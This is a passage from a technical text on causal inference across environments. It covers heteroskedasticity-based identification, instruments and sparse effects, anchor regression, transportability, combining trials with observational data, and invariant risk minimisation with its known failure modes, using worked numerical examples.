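Economists have applied identification through heteroskedasticity to questions where experiments are scarce. *Using Heteroscedasticity to Estimate the Returns to Education* (Hogan and Rigobon, 2002) applied it to the effect of schooling on earnings. *Once Again, is Openness Good for Growth?* (Lee, Ricci and Rigobon, 2004) found that openness to trade has a small positive effect on economic growth and that growth also affects openness. These results are only as credible as the assumption that the coefficients stayed fixed while the variances changed.

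### When exactly one thing changes

Kivva and colleagues ask what two environments reveal if only one part of the training model differs between them. They write the treatment equation as T = αU + e_t, so that α is the effect of motivation on hours. The effect b must be the same in both environments. The table gives their results, with the answers from the simple ratio of differences in the training example:

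| What differs in the second city | Is b identifiable? | Required non-Gaussian noise | Ratio of differences when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of e_t | yes | none | 1 |
| Distribution of U | yes | e_t | 3 |
| α, from 1 to 2 | yes, except for coincidental coefficients | U | 5/3 |
| g, from 2 to 3 | yes | e_t | undefined |
| Distribution of e_y | no | – | undefined |
| Either e_t or U, the analyst doesn't know which | two candidates | see below | 1 or 3 |
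| Both e_t and U | no | – | between 1 and 3 if both variances rise |

The first row generalises the ratio. If the timetables differ in some respect other than their variance, the analyst looks for the lowest power k at which the average of Tᵏ differs between the cities and computes

b = (E₂[Y·Tᵏ⁻¹] − E₁[Y·Tᵏ⁻¹]) / (E₂[Tᵏ] − E₁[Tᵏ]).

With k = 2, this is the formula from the start of the section. With k = 3, it uses a difference in skewness. Gaussian noise is not a problem in this row as long as the variance changes. Causal Dantzig allows confounding between a covariate and the outcome, although Kivva and colleagues mistakenly write that it does not. Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed the method mainly for such confounding, and with one covariate of mean zero their estimator is this formula with k = 2.

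In the second row, the ratio gives b + g/α = 3, and the analyst has to find and subtract g/α = 2. Multiplying hours by the ratio and subtracting earnings removes motivation:

3T − Y = 2e_t − e_y.

The quantity 3T − Y shares only the timetable noise e_t with T = U + e_t. If e_t is skewed, with third moment m, the average of (3T − Y)²T is 4m and the average of (3T − Y)T² is 2m. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, so b = 3 − 2 = 1. If e_t is non-Gaussian but not skewed, higher moments work the same way. If all the noises are Gaussian, m and its higher-order counterparts are zero, and every b from 0.5 to 2 is consistent with the data from both cities, even when the analyst knows that only motivation changed.

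When α changes, perhaps because the second city recruits more selectively, Y − bT has the same distribution in both cities only at the true b. Equating its variances gives

11 − 8b + 2b² = 18 − 18b + 5b²,

whose solutions are 1 and 7/3. Higher moments of U then show which is right. When g changes, hours have the same distribution in both cities and only earnings differ, so the ratio of differences has a denominator of zero. The procedure of Kivva and colleagues first obtains 2b + g₁ + g₂ from the changes in Var(Y) and Cov(T, Y), and again needs higher moments to separate b from the rest. If the data include other, measured confounders, the analyst can regress T and Y on these first and apply the procedures to the residuals.

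The last row of the table is an impossibility theorem, proved by the same exchange of roles that made a single non-Gaussian source ambiguous. If the timetable noise is treated as the confounder, the effect becomes b + g/α, which is 3 instead of 1 in the training example. This new model produces exactly the same hours and earnings in each city, and both noises still change between cities, so no statistical procedure can choose between 1 and 3. Adding cities that differ only in these two noises would not help, because the exchange works in all environments at once.

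The same exchange explains the row with two candidates. A change in timetables under one model is a change in motivation under the other. If the noises are non-Gaussian, the analyst can compute the answer under each assumption and will get 1 and 3 whichever change took place.

Kivva and colleagues tested their procedures only on synthetic data. They drew the noises from exponential distributions and, where a noise differed between environments, changed its variance by a factor of about four. Their estimates approached the true effect as the samples grew, while two versions of linear regression stayed biased at every sample size. In small samples, their estimates varied more than the regression estimates. They obtained similar results with gamma and Gumbel noise. With logistic noise and a change in g, the procedure often picked the wrong moment in small samples, and hence the wrong formula.

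These simulations confirm that the algebra works when exactly one thing changes by a large amount. They do not show how the procedures perform when a second thing also changes slightly, which is probably usual with real cities or hospitals.

### Defending a claim about what changed

Part of the claim can be checked against the data. Kivva and colleagues compare two ratios, the change in Cov(T, Y) divided by the change in Var(T), and the change in Var(Y) divided by the change in Cov(T, Y). In the training example the results are:

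| What changed | First ratio | Second ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Timetables: Var(e_t) from 1 to 4 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Motivation: Var(U) from 1 to 4 | 9/3 = 3 | 27/9 = 3 |
| Recruitment: α from 1 to 2 | 5/3 | 7/5 |

Equal ratios exclude a change in recruitment but can't distinguish the first row from the second. Unequal ratios are harder to interpret than Kivva and colleagues' procedure implies, because the procedure assumes that only one thing changed. If Var(U) rises by 1 and Var(e_t) by 2, the ratios are 5/3 and 11/5, and an analyst following the procedure would conclude that recruitment changed. The equation for b would then have no real solution, which would at least alert the analyst to a problem. If Var(U) falls by 0.5 and Var(e_t) rises by 2, the equation has the solutions −1 and 5/3, and nothing alerts the analyst that both are wrong.

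Choosing between timetables and motivation requires knowledge from outside these two variables, and the best source is usually the history of how the difference arose. Two cities may differ in their residents as well as their timetables. If a single city reorganised its timetables in one year, the population before and after is much the same, and the analyst can look up who decided on the change and why. The case for timetables would be weaker if the centres had introduced evening classes to attract people who weren't enrolling, since the new timetable would then have changed who trains.

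In economics, the environments are often periods of calm and turmoil, and the analyst must also decide where one ends and the next begins. Lewis points out that tracking the changing covariances over time requires specific assumptions about how the variances evolve, and proposes an alternative argument for identification. In *Testing Identification via Heteroskedasticity in Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, Lütkepohl, Meitz and colleagues (2018) developed tests for the time-series models that macroeconomists use. These tests check whether the variances changed in a way that allows identification, but do not establish that the coefficients stayed fixed.

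A third environment makes it possible to check whether the comparisons agree. If Var(e_t) is 2 in a third city and nothing else differs from the first, then Var(T) is 3 and Cov(T, Y) is 5, and every pair of cities gives an effect of 1. If motivation had changed in the third city instead, comparing it with the first would give 3, and the disagreement would mean that at least one comparison is invalid. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the cities differ only in motivation, every pair gives the same wrong effect of 3.

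Even a noisy measurement of the confounder can help determine what changed between the cities. Adjusting for the questionnaire score Z = U + e_z removed only a third of the bias in the single-city example because the score is noisy. But the covariance between hours and the score equals Var(U), however large the noise. It stays at 1 if only the timetables differ and rises from 1 to 4 if only motivation does. With 100 people per city, the standard error of this change is about 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the two explanations would usually be easy to tell apart. This check works only if the questionnaire measures motivation the same way in both cities and its errors are unrelated to hours of training. Earnings from before the programme could serve the same purpose, since training cannot have affected them.

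## When the environment is an instrument or an experiment

Environments can differ in their averages as well as their variances, and a difference in averages can also remove the bias from a hidden confounder. In the job-training model, T = U + e_t and Y = T + 2U + e_y, where U is unmeasured motivation. Suppose training centres in a second city run longer courses, which raises the average of e_t by 3 and changes nothing else. Average hours and average earnings are then both 3 higher in the second city, so the ratio of the differences is 1, the true effect of an hour of training on earnings.

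This calculation uses the city label as an instrument for training. It ignores differences between people in the same city, which motivation distorts, and compares only the cities' averages. The ratio equals the effect of an hour under four premises:

1. Average hours differ between the cities.
2. The averages of motivation and any other hidden confounder do not differ.
3. The city affects earnings only through training.
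4. An hour of training has the same effect on everyone in both cities.

The data show whether the first premise holds. The table shows what happens when the second or third fails:

| What differs in the second city | Rise in average hours | Rise in average earnings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of e_t is 3 higher | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of e_t is 3 higher, and employers pay everyone 1.5 more | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
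| Average of U is 3 higher | 3 | 9 | 3 |

With Gaussian noise, the data from these two cities cannot distinguish the last two rows from a valid instrument. A model with b = 1.5, g = 1 and Var(e_y) = 2.5 reproduces the second row with no direct effect of the city on earnings. The model with b = 3 and g = −2 reproduces the third row with no change in motivation.

The fourth premise also matters. Suppose people train for 10 hours on average in the first city and 13 in the second, and each hour adds 1 to earnings in the first and 1.5 in the second. Average earnings then differ by 19.5 − 10 = 9.5. Dividing by the 3-hour difference in training gives about 3.2, more than twice the larger effect.

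If a lottery decided who attended the longer courses, the second premise would hold by design. The third might still fail, because the longer courses might include help with job applications.

As with variances, when the difference between cities is small, the estimate needs far more data and small violations bias it more. If average hours differed by only 0.3, a direct effect of 0.15 on earnings would raise the ratio to 1.5.

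### Several covariates and sparse effects

Each comparison with a baseline city gives one equation, in which the change in the average outcome equals the sum, over all p covariates, of the change in the covariate's average times its effect. Finding the p effects therefore requires p linearly independent shifts, and so at least p + 1 cities. Causal Dantzig can work with fewer cities because it also uses variances.

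Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, show that fewer shifts can be enough if the effect is sparse, meaning that most covariates have no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose there are three candidate causes of earnings, and two cities differ from a baseline city as follows:

| | Training | Work placements | Coaching | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
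| Second city | +3 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Third city | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |

Two equations cannot determine three effects. An effect of 1 for training alone fits both, and so do effects of −2 for placements and 2.5 for coaching. But training is the only covariate that fits by itself. Placements alone would need an effect of 3 in the second city and 0.5 in the third, and coaching alone would need 1.5 and 0.5. An analyst who assumes there is only one direct cause can therefore conclude that it is training.

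If placements and coaching were the true causes, with exactly those effects, the same analyst would wrongly choose training. The number of shifts needed depends on whether the analyst is willing to rule out such coincidences. With s direct causes, the analyst needs at least s independent shifts, even when she knows which covariates are the causes. If she doesn't know, s shifts are enough only if no other set of s covariates responds to them in s independent ways, since such a set would fit equally well. With s + 1 shifts in general position, the sparsest solution is correct except for coincidental values of the effects.

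In *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*, Schur, Pfister and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee that any effect with at most s non-zero entries can be identified. This requires at least 2s shifts, because two such effects can differ in up to 2s entries and the shifts must be able to distinguish them.

Pfister and Peters's estimator, spaceIV, tries single covariates first, then pairs, then larger sets. For each set, it finds the coefficients that leave the residual least correlated with the instruments. It stops at the first set size for which a test does not reject zero correlation between them.

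In simulations, spaceIV was tested on 2,000 random models with 20 covariates, 10 instruments and two direct causes. In the 1,867 models that met the paper's conditions, spaceIV's median error fell towards zero as the sample grew. It did worse in 83 others, where the instruments moved the true causes in enough ways but another pair of covariates could also fit, so spaceIV could choose the wrong pair.

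The main results assume that no covariate is an effect of the outcome. For example, if savings are earnings plus noise, average savings and average earnings shift by the same amount in every city. Savings alone then fit every equation with a coefficient of 1, and spaceIV would select savings over two true causes.

### Covariates and outcomes from different samples

Because the instrument calculation needs only averages, the treatment and outcome records can come from different people. Geneticists often use one study to estimate how genetic variants affect a trait such as cholesterol, and another to estimate how the same variants affect a disease. *Sparse Causal Effect Estimation using Two-Sample Summary Statistics* (Huang, Pfister and Bowden, 2024) adapts spaceIV to such published estimates.

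Schur and colleagues study experiments with many conditions and few records in each. Measuring gene activity often destroys the cell, so biologists must measure growth in other cells that received the same intervention. Two assumptions link the samples. First, the covariates must have the same average under each condition in both samples, with the conditions equally common in each. Second, in the sample that supplies the outcomes, the outcome's error must average zero under every condition, which corresponds to the second and third premises above.

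The standard estimator averages the covariates and outcomes within each condition and regresses the average outcomes on the average covariates. It works only if each condition has many records. Suppose the true effect of hours on earnings is 1, average hours vary across thousands of cities with variance 1, and hours within each city have variance 2. With two people per city, sampling noise adds another 1 to the variance of the averages. If the earnings come from two other people in each city, the noise is unrelated to their earnings, and the slope is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the same two people supply both, their motivation affects both averages, and the slope is (1 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1.5. Adding cities does not remove either bias.

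*Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) examines the bias that arises when the same people supply both measurements in large collections of randomised experiments, many with very small effects. It shows that the standard method is biased even with infinitely many experiments, and that a penalty favouring sparse solutions can reduce the bias.

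For separate samples, Schur and colleagues propose an estimator called SplitUP, which divides the covariate records from each condition into two halves and multiplies the average of one half by the average of the other. In the example, it multiplies one person's hours by the other's. The two people's individual deviations are independent, so the product averages 1 across cities, which is the variance of average hours without the noise. Dividing the covariance, which is also 1, by this variance gives the true effect.

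Schur and colleagues prove that SplitUP's estimate approaches the true effect as the number of conditions grows, even if the number of records per condition stays fixed. In simulations with few conditions and many records in each, SplitUP was less accurate than an estimator that doesn't split the data, because splitting adds variance.

### Anchor regression

An analyst who doubts the second or third premise can still look for predictions that stay accurate when environments shift. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed for this purpose, chooses the coefficients b that minimise

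E[(R − R̄_A)²] + γ E[R̄_A²], where R = Y − Xb.

Here A is the environment label and R̄_A is the average residual in environment A. The first term measures prediction errors within environments. The second penalises differences in the average residual between environments, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has the same equations as the training example. Two equally large cities have average hours of 1 above and 1 below the overall average. The variance of hours within each city is 2 and their covariance with earnings is 4, while the differences between the cities contribute 1 to each. The coefficient is therefore

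b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

With γ = 0, this is 2, the slope within each city. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, and the coefficient is 5/3, as in a regression on the pooled data. As γ grows, the coefficient approaches 1, the instrumental-variable estimate. The table gives the mean squared prediction error in a new city where average hours differ from the overall average:

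| Shift in average hours | γ = 0 (b = 2) | γ = 1 (b = 5/3) | γ = 5 (b = 9/7) | Unlimited γ (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Predictions based on the true effect have the same error however large the shift is, but for small shifts they are less accurate than predictions based on the biased coefficients. This is because motivated people train more and earn more, and a prediction that uses only the true effect ignores this association.

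Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised error equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifts. In the example, the set contains all shifts of up to √γ hours in either direction, so γ = 5 gives the best protection against shifts of up to about 2.2 hours. In general, the protection covers shifts in the same directions as those between the training environments, up to a size that grows with γ, but not shifts in new directions. The proof assumes a linear model.

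The theorem doesn't require the environment to be a valid instrument. Suppose the two cities differ in average motivation instead of course length. The coefficient then approaches 3 as γ grows, although the true effect is 1. But in a new city where average motivation is 2 units above the overall average, predicting earnings with the true effect gives a mean squared error of 21, while using the coefficient for γ = 5, about 2.7, gives 4.3. The biased coefficient is therefore better for forecasting earnings there, but deciding whether to lengthen the courses requires the true effect, which these data don't identify.

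Rothenhäusler and colleagues also argue that a coefficient is causal if anchor regression and ordinary regression give the same value, but there are exceptions. For example, if the averages of U and e_t both rise by 1 in the second city, hours rise by 2 and earnings by 4. The coefficient is then 2 for every γ, even though motivation still confounds the relationship.

### Applying a trial to another population

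Hidden confounders cannot bias the comparison in a randomised trial, but the participants may differ from the people the analyst wants to study. Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed transportability, a theory for determining when experimental results from one population identify an effect in another. It is part of data fusion, a larger research programme on combining experimental and observational data from different populations.

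The analyst draws a causal graph and marks every mechanism that may differ between the populations. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, then helps to derive a formula that uses only the available data, if one exists. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in the distribution of a covariate Z that precedes the treatment, and the formula is

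P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P*(z),

where P refers to the trial and P* to the target population. For example, suppose a trial of job training gives these results:

| | Employed without training | Employed with training | Share of the trial | Share of the target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School diploma | 50% | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| No diploma | 30% | 35% | 50% | 80% |

In the trial, training raises employment by 12.5 percentage points on average. In the target population, the formula gives employment rates of 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 35% = 42% with training and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34% without, so the effect is 8 points.

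The linking assumption is that people with the same Z have the same chance of employment under each treatment in both populations. If the target city has fewer vacancies, the mechanism for employment differs too, and reweighting by diploma doesn't correct for that. The trial must also include every relevant group. If everyone in it had a diploma, it would provide no information about the 80% of the target population without one.

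### Correcting an observational study with a small trial

The transport formula uses only the distribution of Z from the target population, but analysts often also have observational records of treatments and outcomes there. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) takes as its typical case a large confounded dataset that covers the target population and a small trial that covers only part of it.

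Let τ(x) be the average effect for people with covariates x, and let ω(x) be the difference between treated and untreated people with these covariates in the observational data. The difference η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x) is the correction for confounding. Kallus and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Estimate ω from the observational data with any suitable method.
2. In the trial, give each participant a score whose average is τ(x). If half the participants receive the treatment, the score is 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one.
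3. Regress the score minus the estimate of ω(x) on the covariates, which gives a linear estimate of η. Add this to the estimate of ω for everyone in the target population.

Two assumptions link the sources. First, people with the same covariates must have the same average effect in both, so taking part in the trial must not change how they respond. Second, η must be linear in the covariates, or follow some other formula with a few unknown numbers that the trial can determine. Kallus and colleagues note that this second assumption is weaker than assuming no hidden confounding, because without hidden confounding η = 0, which is also linear.

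In one simulation, x lies between −1 and 1 in the trial and mostly between −3 and 3 in the observational study. The true effect is 1 + 2x + 0.75x², and the observational comparison gives this effect plus x. At x = 2, the true effect is 8 and the observational comparison gives 10. A straight line fitted to the effect in the trial would predict only 5.25, because it leaves out the x² term. The method estimates the curve from the observational data and uses the trial only to learn the correction, which is a straight line, so with enough data it gives 8.

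The trial cannot show whether the correction stays linear outside the range the trial covers. If the observational comparison were too high by x³, the best-fitting line between −1 and 1 would have a slope of 0.6. At x = 2, the method would subtract 1.2, but the comparison would be too high by 8.

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on real data from STAR, a 1980s Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They had first-grade test scores for 4,218 pupils and used between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the small trial. To create a confounded dataset from the rest, they removed the better-scoring half of the pupils in small classes and hid where the schools were. The corrected estimates matched the withheld experimental results better than estimates from either source alone. But the researchers created this confounding themselves,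 and it may not resemble how real schools assign pupils to classes.

### Short trials and long-term outcomes

Trials often end before the outcome of interest occurs. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020), in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects*, want to know how small classes affect eighth-grade test scores in New York. Their STAR data end in third grade, while the New York school records include both third-grade and eighth-grade scores but may be confounded. The average differences between small and regular classes are:

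| | Third grade | Eighth grade |
|---|---|---|
| STAR (randomised) | +0.181 | not available |
| New York (observational) | −0.087 | −0.183 |

Athey and colleagues assume that pupils with the same recorded characteristics would have the same distribution of scores in both places if they were in the same type of class. The gap of 0.268 in third grade must then come from confounding in New York, for example because schools put struggling pupils in small classes. Athey and colleagues prove that this assumption and the randomisation in STAR are not enough to identify the effect on eighth-grade scores, because the trial provides no information about confounding in eighth grade.

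They therefore add an assumption called latent unconfoundedness. Among New York pupils who have the same recorded characteristics and would get the same third-grade score in a small class, actually attending a small class must be unrelated to the eighth-grade score they would get after attending one. The same must hold for regular classes. In other words, the recorded characteristics and third-grade scores must together capture everything that confounds the eighth-grade comparison.

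Under this assumption, an analyst can fill in each STAR pupil's missing eighth-grade score with the average for New York pupils with the same class type, third-grade score and characteristics. The long-term effect is the difference in average filled-in scores between small and regular classes, after adjusting for differences between the two populations.

A linear version without recorded characteristics shows how the correction works. Let δ be the number of points by which eighth-grade scores rise per point of third-grade score, among New York pupils in the same type of class. The confounding in eighth grade is then δ times the confounding in third grade, and the corrected effect is

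−0.183 − δ(−0.087 − 0.181) = −0.183 + 0.268δ.

This is positive if δ is above about 0.68. Athey and colleagues report that their full analysis gives positive estimates.

The result depends on attributing the whole third-grade gap to confounding. If small classes had no effect on third-grade scores in New York, the confounding there would be −0.087 instead of −0.268, and with δ = 1 the corrected effect would be −0.096 instead of +0.085. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether the gap reflects confounding in New York or a real difference between the two populations.

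Latent unconfoundedness is also a strong assumption. It would fail if schools chose small classes for pupils whose family problems affect their scores only years later. Test scores are a noisy measure of ability, so if schools assign classes by ability, pupils with the same third-grade score can still differ in ability. The correction then removes only part of the bias, as happened with the motivation questionnaire.

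Later work tries to relax this assumption. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) allows hidden confounders to affect both short-term and long-term outcomes directly, and uses several short-term outcomes instead of one. Cai, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning*, use differences between several data sources to recover the hidden confounders. They tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

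## Learning invariant features from raw data

The methods described so far choose among recorded variables, such as hours of training, savings or birth weight. A photograph is recorded as pixels and a text as characters, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. An analyst therefore has to find the relevant quantities, such as the shape of an animal, before asking which of them are stable.

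The standard example is a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. If most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, the network may learn to recognise the landscape and then fail on a cow at the beach. Landscape is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data without causing it. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the relation between landscape and label is unstable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training method that uses such differences.

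### The two-level objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the method solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

The outer level optimizes for accurate predictions. The inner level requires w to be optimal in each environment separately, given the same features. A representation that encodes only the landscape doesn't meet this requirement, because the best prediction for a photograph with grass differs between the two countries.

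For squared error and the usual classification loss, the inner condition holds exactly when the average outcome given the features is the same in every environment, at all feature values that the environments share. This is weaker than the condition in invariant causal prediction because it allows the outcome to be noisier in some environments than in others.

IRM's advantage over a search through subsets is clearest when the recorded variables are mixtures of the underlying ones. In the earlier example, hours of training X1 affect earnings, earnings affect savings X2, and the second city has both more varied hours and noisier savings. If the records contain only the sum A = X1 + X2 and the difference B = X1 − X2, the relation with earnings differs between the cities for A, for B and for both together, so invariant causal prediction returns no variables. IRM can form new features, and (A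 + B)/2, which equals hours, satisfies its condition. It is the only linear combination that does, apart from the trivial answer of always predicting the average.

If the cities differ only in how much hours vary, (X1 + X2)/2 also satisfies the condition and predicts better, so IRM includes savings, as EILLS did.

### The practical penalty

Checking the inner condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1. It lets Φ produce the prediction itself, fixes w at the number 1, and minimises

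Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ( dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ].

The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, no such rescaling would help. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the method gives up to bring the derivatives closer to zero. The penalty is easy to compute for a neural network, but with squared error it checks only whether the prediction is uncorrelated with its error in each environment. EILLS checks whether each selected covariate is uncorrelated with the error.

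Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee that, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, holds only when both the representation and the classifier are linear. The theorem allows mixed variables, such as A and B above, and does not need Gaussian data. But it requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of raw measurements and r is the number of independent features that Φ retains. With 100 measurements and 10 features, that is at least 100 environments.

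### Coloured digits

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the final label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The shape of the digit predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour is therefore the better predictor in training, but it is correct only 10% of the time in the test environment.

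| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

With only two training environments, IRMv1 comes within about six points of a network that never saw the colours. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction attempt, reached similar figures, with more than 60% accuracy in the test environment, but only after extensive tuning. Its results also depended on the random seed. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave the same output for every image and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

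An analyst who tuned λ by checking accuracy on more images from the training environments would choose the model that relies on colour, since it scores about 87% there, compared with 71% for the other model. To choose the other model, the analyst has to know or assume that the relation between colour and label will change.

### Equalising losses and minimising the worst loss

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compares the losses themselves. It minimises

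Σ_e R_e + β · (variance of R_e across environments).

Predicting from colour gives error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, while predicting from the digit gives 25% in both. A large β therefore favours the digit. The rationale is that losses that are equal across the training environments should stay similar under larger shifts of the same kind.

Equal losses and a stable relation between features and outcome are different conditions. If earnings were noisier in the second city, with Var(e_y) equal to 2 instead of 1, a prediction based on the true effect of training would have a loss of 1 in the first city and 2 in the second. Risk extrapolation would penalise this prediction, although it satisfies IRM's condition. Krueger and colleagues show that a version of their method recovers causal mechanisms in some models, but the objective itself rewards equal losses and is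 not defined in terms of causes.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in the group where it is largest. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) applied it to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*. Because the objective depends only on the worst group's loss, the model may keep a spurious feature that improves prediction in every group. When the two coloured-digit environments are the groups, predicting from colour gives a worst-group error of 20% and predicting from the digit gives 25%, so group DRO favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, minimising the worst loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses. No weighting makes the model drop the spurious feature if that feature is the better predictor in every environment.

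Group DRO gives a different result with different groups. Suppose one group contains the images whose colour agrees with their label and the other contains the rest. Predicting from colour is then always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, while predicting from the digit is right 75% of the time in both, so Group DRO would select the digit predictor. The information about which feature is spurious comes from the groups, which somebody has to supply.

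### Inferring the environments

Often nobody has recorded the environment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer it from the data in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the reference model.
2. Hold this model fixed and assign each training example to one of two environments, choosing the assignment that makes the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
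3. Train a new model from scratch with IRMv1 or group DRO, using these environments.

If the reference model relies only on colour, one split that violates invariance as much as possible puts the images whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the rest in the other. These two environments differ much more than the original hand-made ones, in which colour agrees with the label for 80% and 90% of images. Creager and colleagues report better test accuracy than with the hand-made environments. They also applied the method to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy by 18% in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land.

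The method replaces knowledge about the sources with an assumption that ordinary training picks up the spurious feature. If the reference model relied on the digit instead, the same procedure would separate images by whether the digit agrees with the label. Colour would agree with the label 85% of the time within each of these environments, so it would look stable and the new model would discard the digit. This could happen if the experimenters flipped only 10% of the labels, because the digit would then predict the label better than colour. We can't tell from the pooled data alone which feature is the cause, because the data only show how often each one agrees with the label.

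The split also uses the outcome, which Peters and colleagues ruled out for environments because it can destroy a true invariance. Creager and colleagues note that splitting the examples by label, with one label in each environment, also violates invariance as much as possible. No feature that occurs in both environments could then pass IRM's condition. The inferred groups can improve accuracy where a model does badly, but they are weaker evidence about causation than separate hospitals or cities.

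### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment and the others have a relation that varies. All features are Gaussian given the label, and the data are unlimited. If the raw input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features when there are more environments than environment-dependent features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest loss uses environment-dependent features.

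Among examples labeled +1, two such features with equal noise might average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. The signs are reversed among examples labeled −1. The sum of the two features then averages 3 or −3 in both environments, with the same noise, so it passes the test for invariance and improves the predictions. A third environment with averages of 2 and 2 would show that the sum is not invariant, because it would average 4 or −4 there. Images may contain hundreds of features like these, but few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

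Even when IRM succeeds in this model, it finds a stable relation without identifying a cause, because the label might produce the stable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues write their model in that direction and note that the data fit the opposite direction equally well.

The problem is more serious for non-linear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features when an input resembles those from the training environments, and switches to the environment-dependent features otherwise. With 1,000 environment-dependent features, it can agree with the best stable predictor on all but one in ten trillion training inputs, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input. If the environment-dependent features also reverse their relation to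 the label strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time.

This theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on the training objective. It doesn't show that training a neural network would find it, and in the coloured-digits experiment training evidently found something better. But the objective can't have ruled out the theorem's predictor, so any success must also come from the type of network, the optimiser or the similarity of the test data to the training data.

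### When the penalty misses the invariant predictor

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure that needs only two binary features. They reduce the coloured-digits task to a label of 1 or −1, a digit feature that agrees with it 90% of the time, and a colour feature that agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, colour agrees 10% of the time. Three predictors have these losses, where always predicting zero would give 0.5:

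| Environment | Ordinary training | Full IRM condition | IRMv1 condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The last column shows results for the predictor with the lowest training loss among those whose IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero. This predictor does worse in the test than the one from ordinary training.

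The failure occurs because the penalty tests only a rescaling of the predictions. When digit and colour both indicate the label 1, this predictor gives 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When the digit indicates 1 and the colour indicates −1, it gives 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The predictions are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and these errors cancel in the single number that the penalty is based on. The full IRM condition compares the averages separately for each case, so this predictor would not satisfy it.

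Kamath and colleagues prove that this failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments, so it differs from the problem Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. The failure depends on the agreement rates, though. With those of the original experiment (75% for the digit, and 80% and 90% for colour), the simplified condition selects the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM is sensitive to sampling. In finite samples, even the digit's relation to the label differs slightly between environments, so a strict test would reject the true invariant predictor.

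### Evidence from benchmarks

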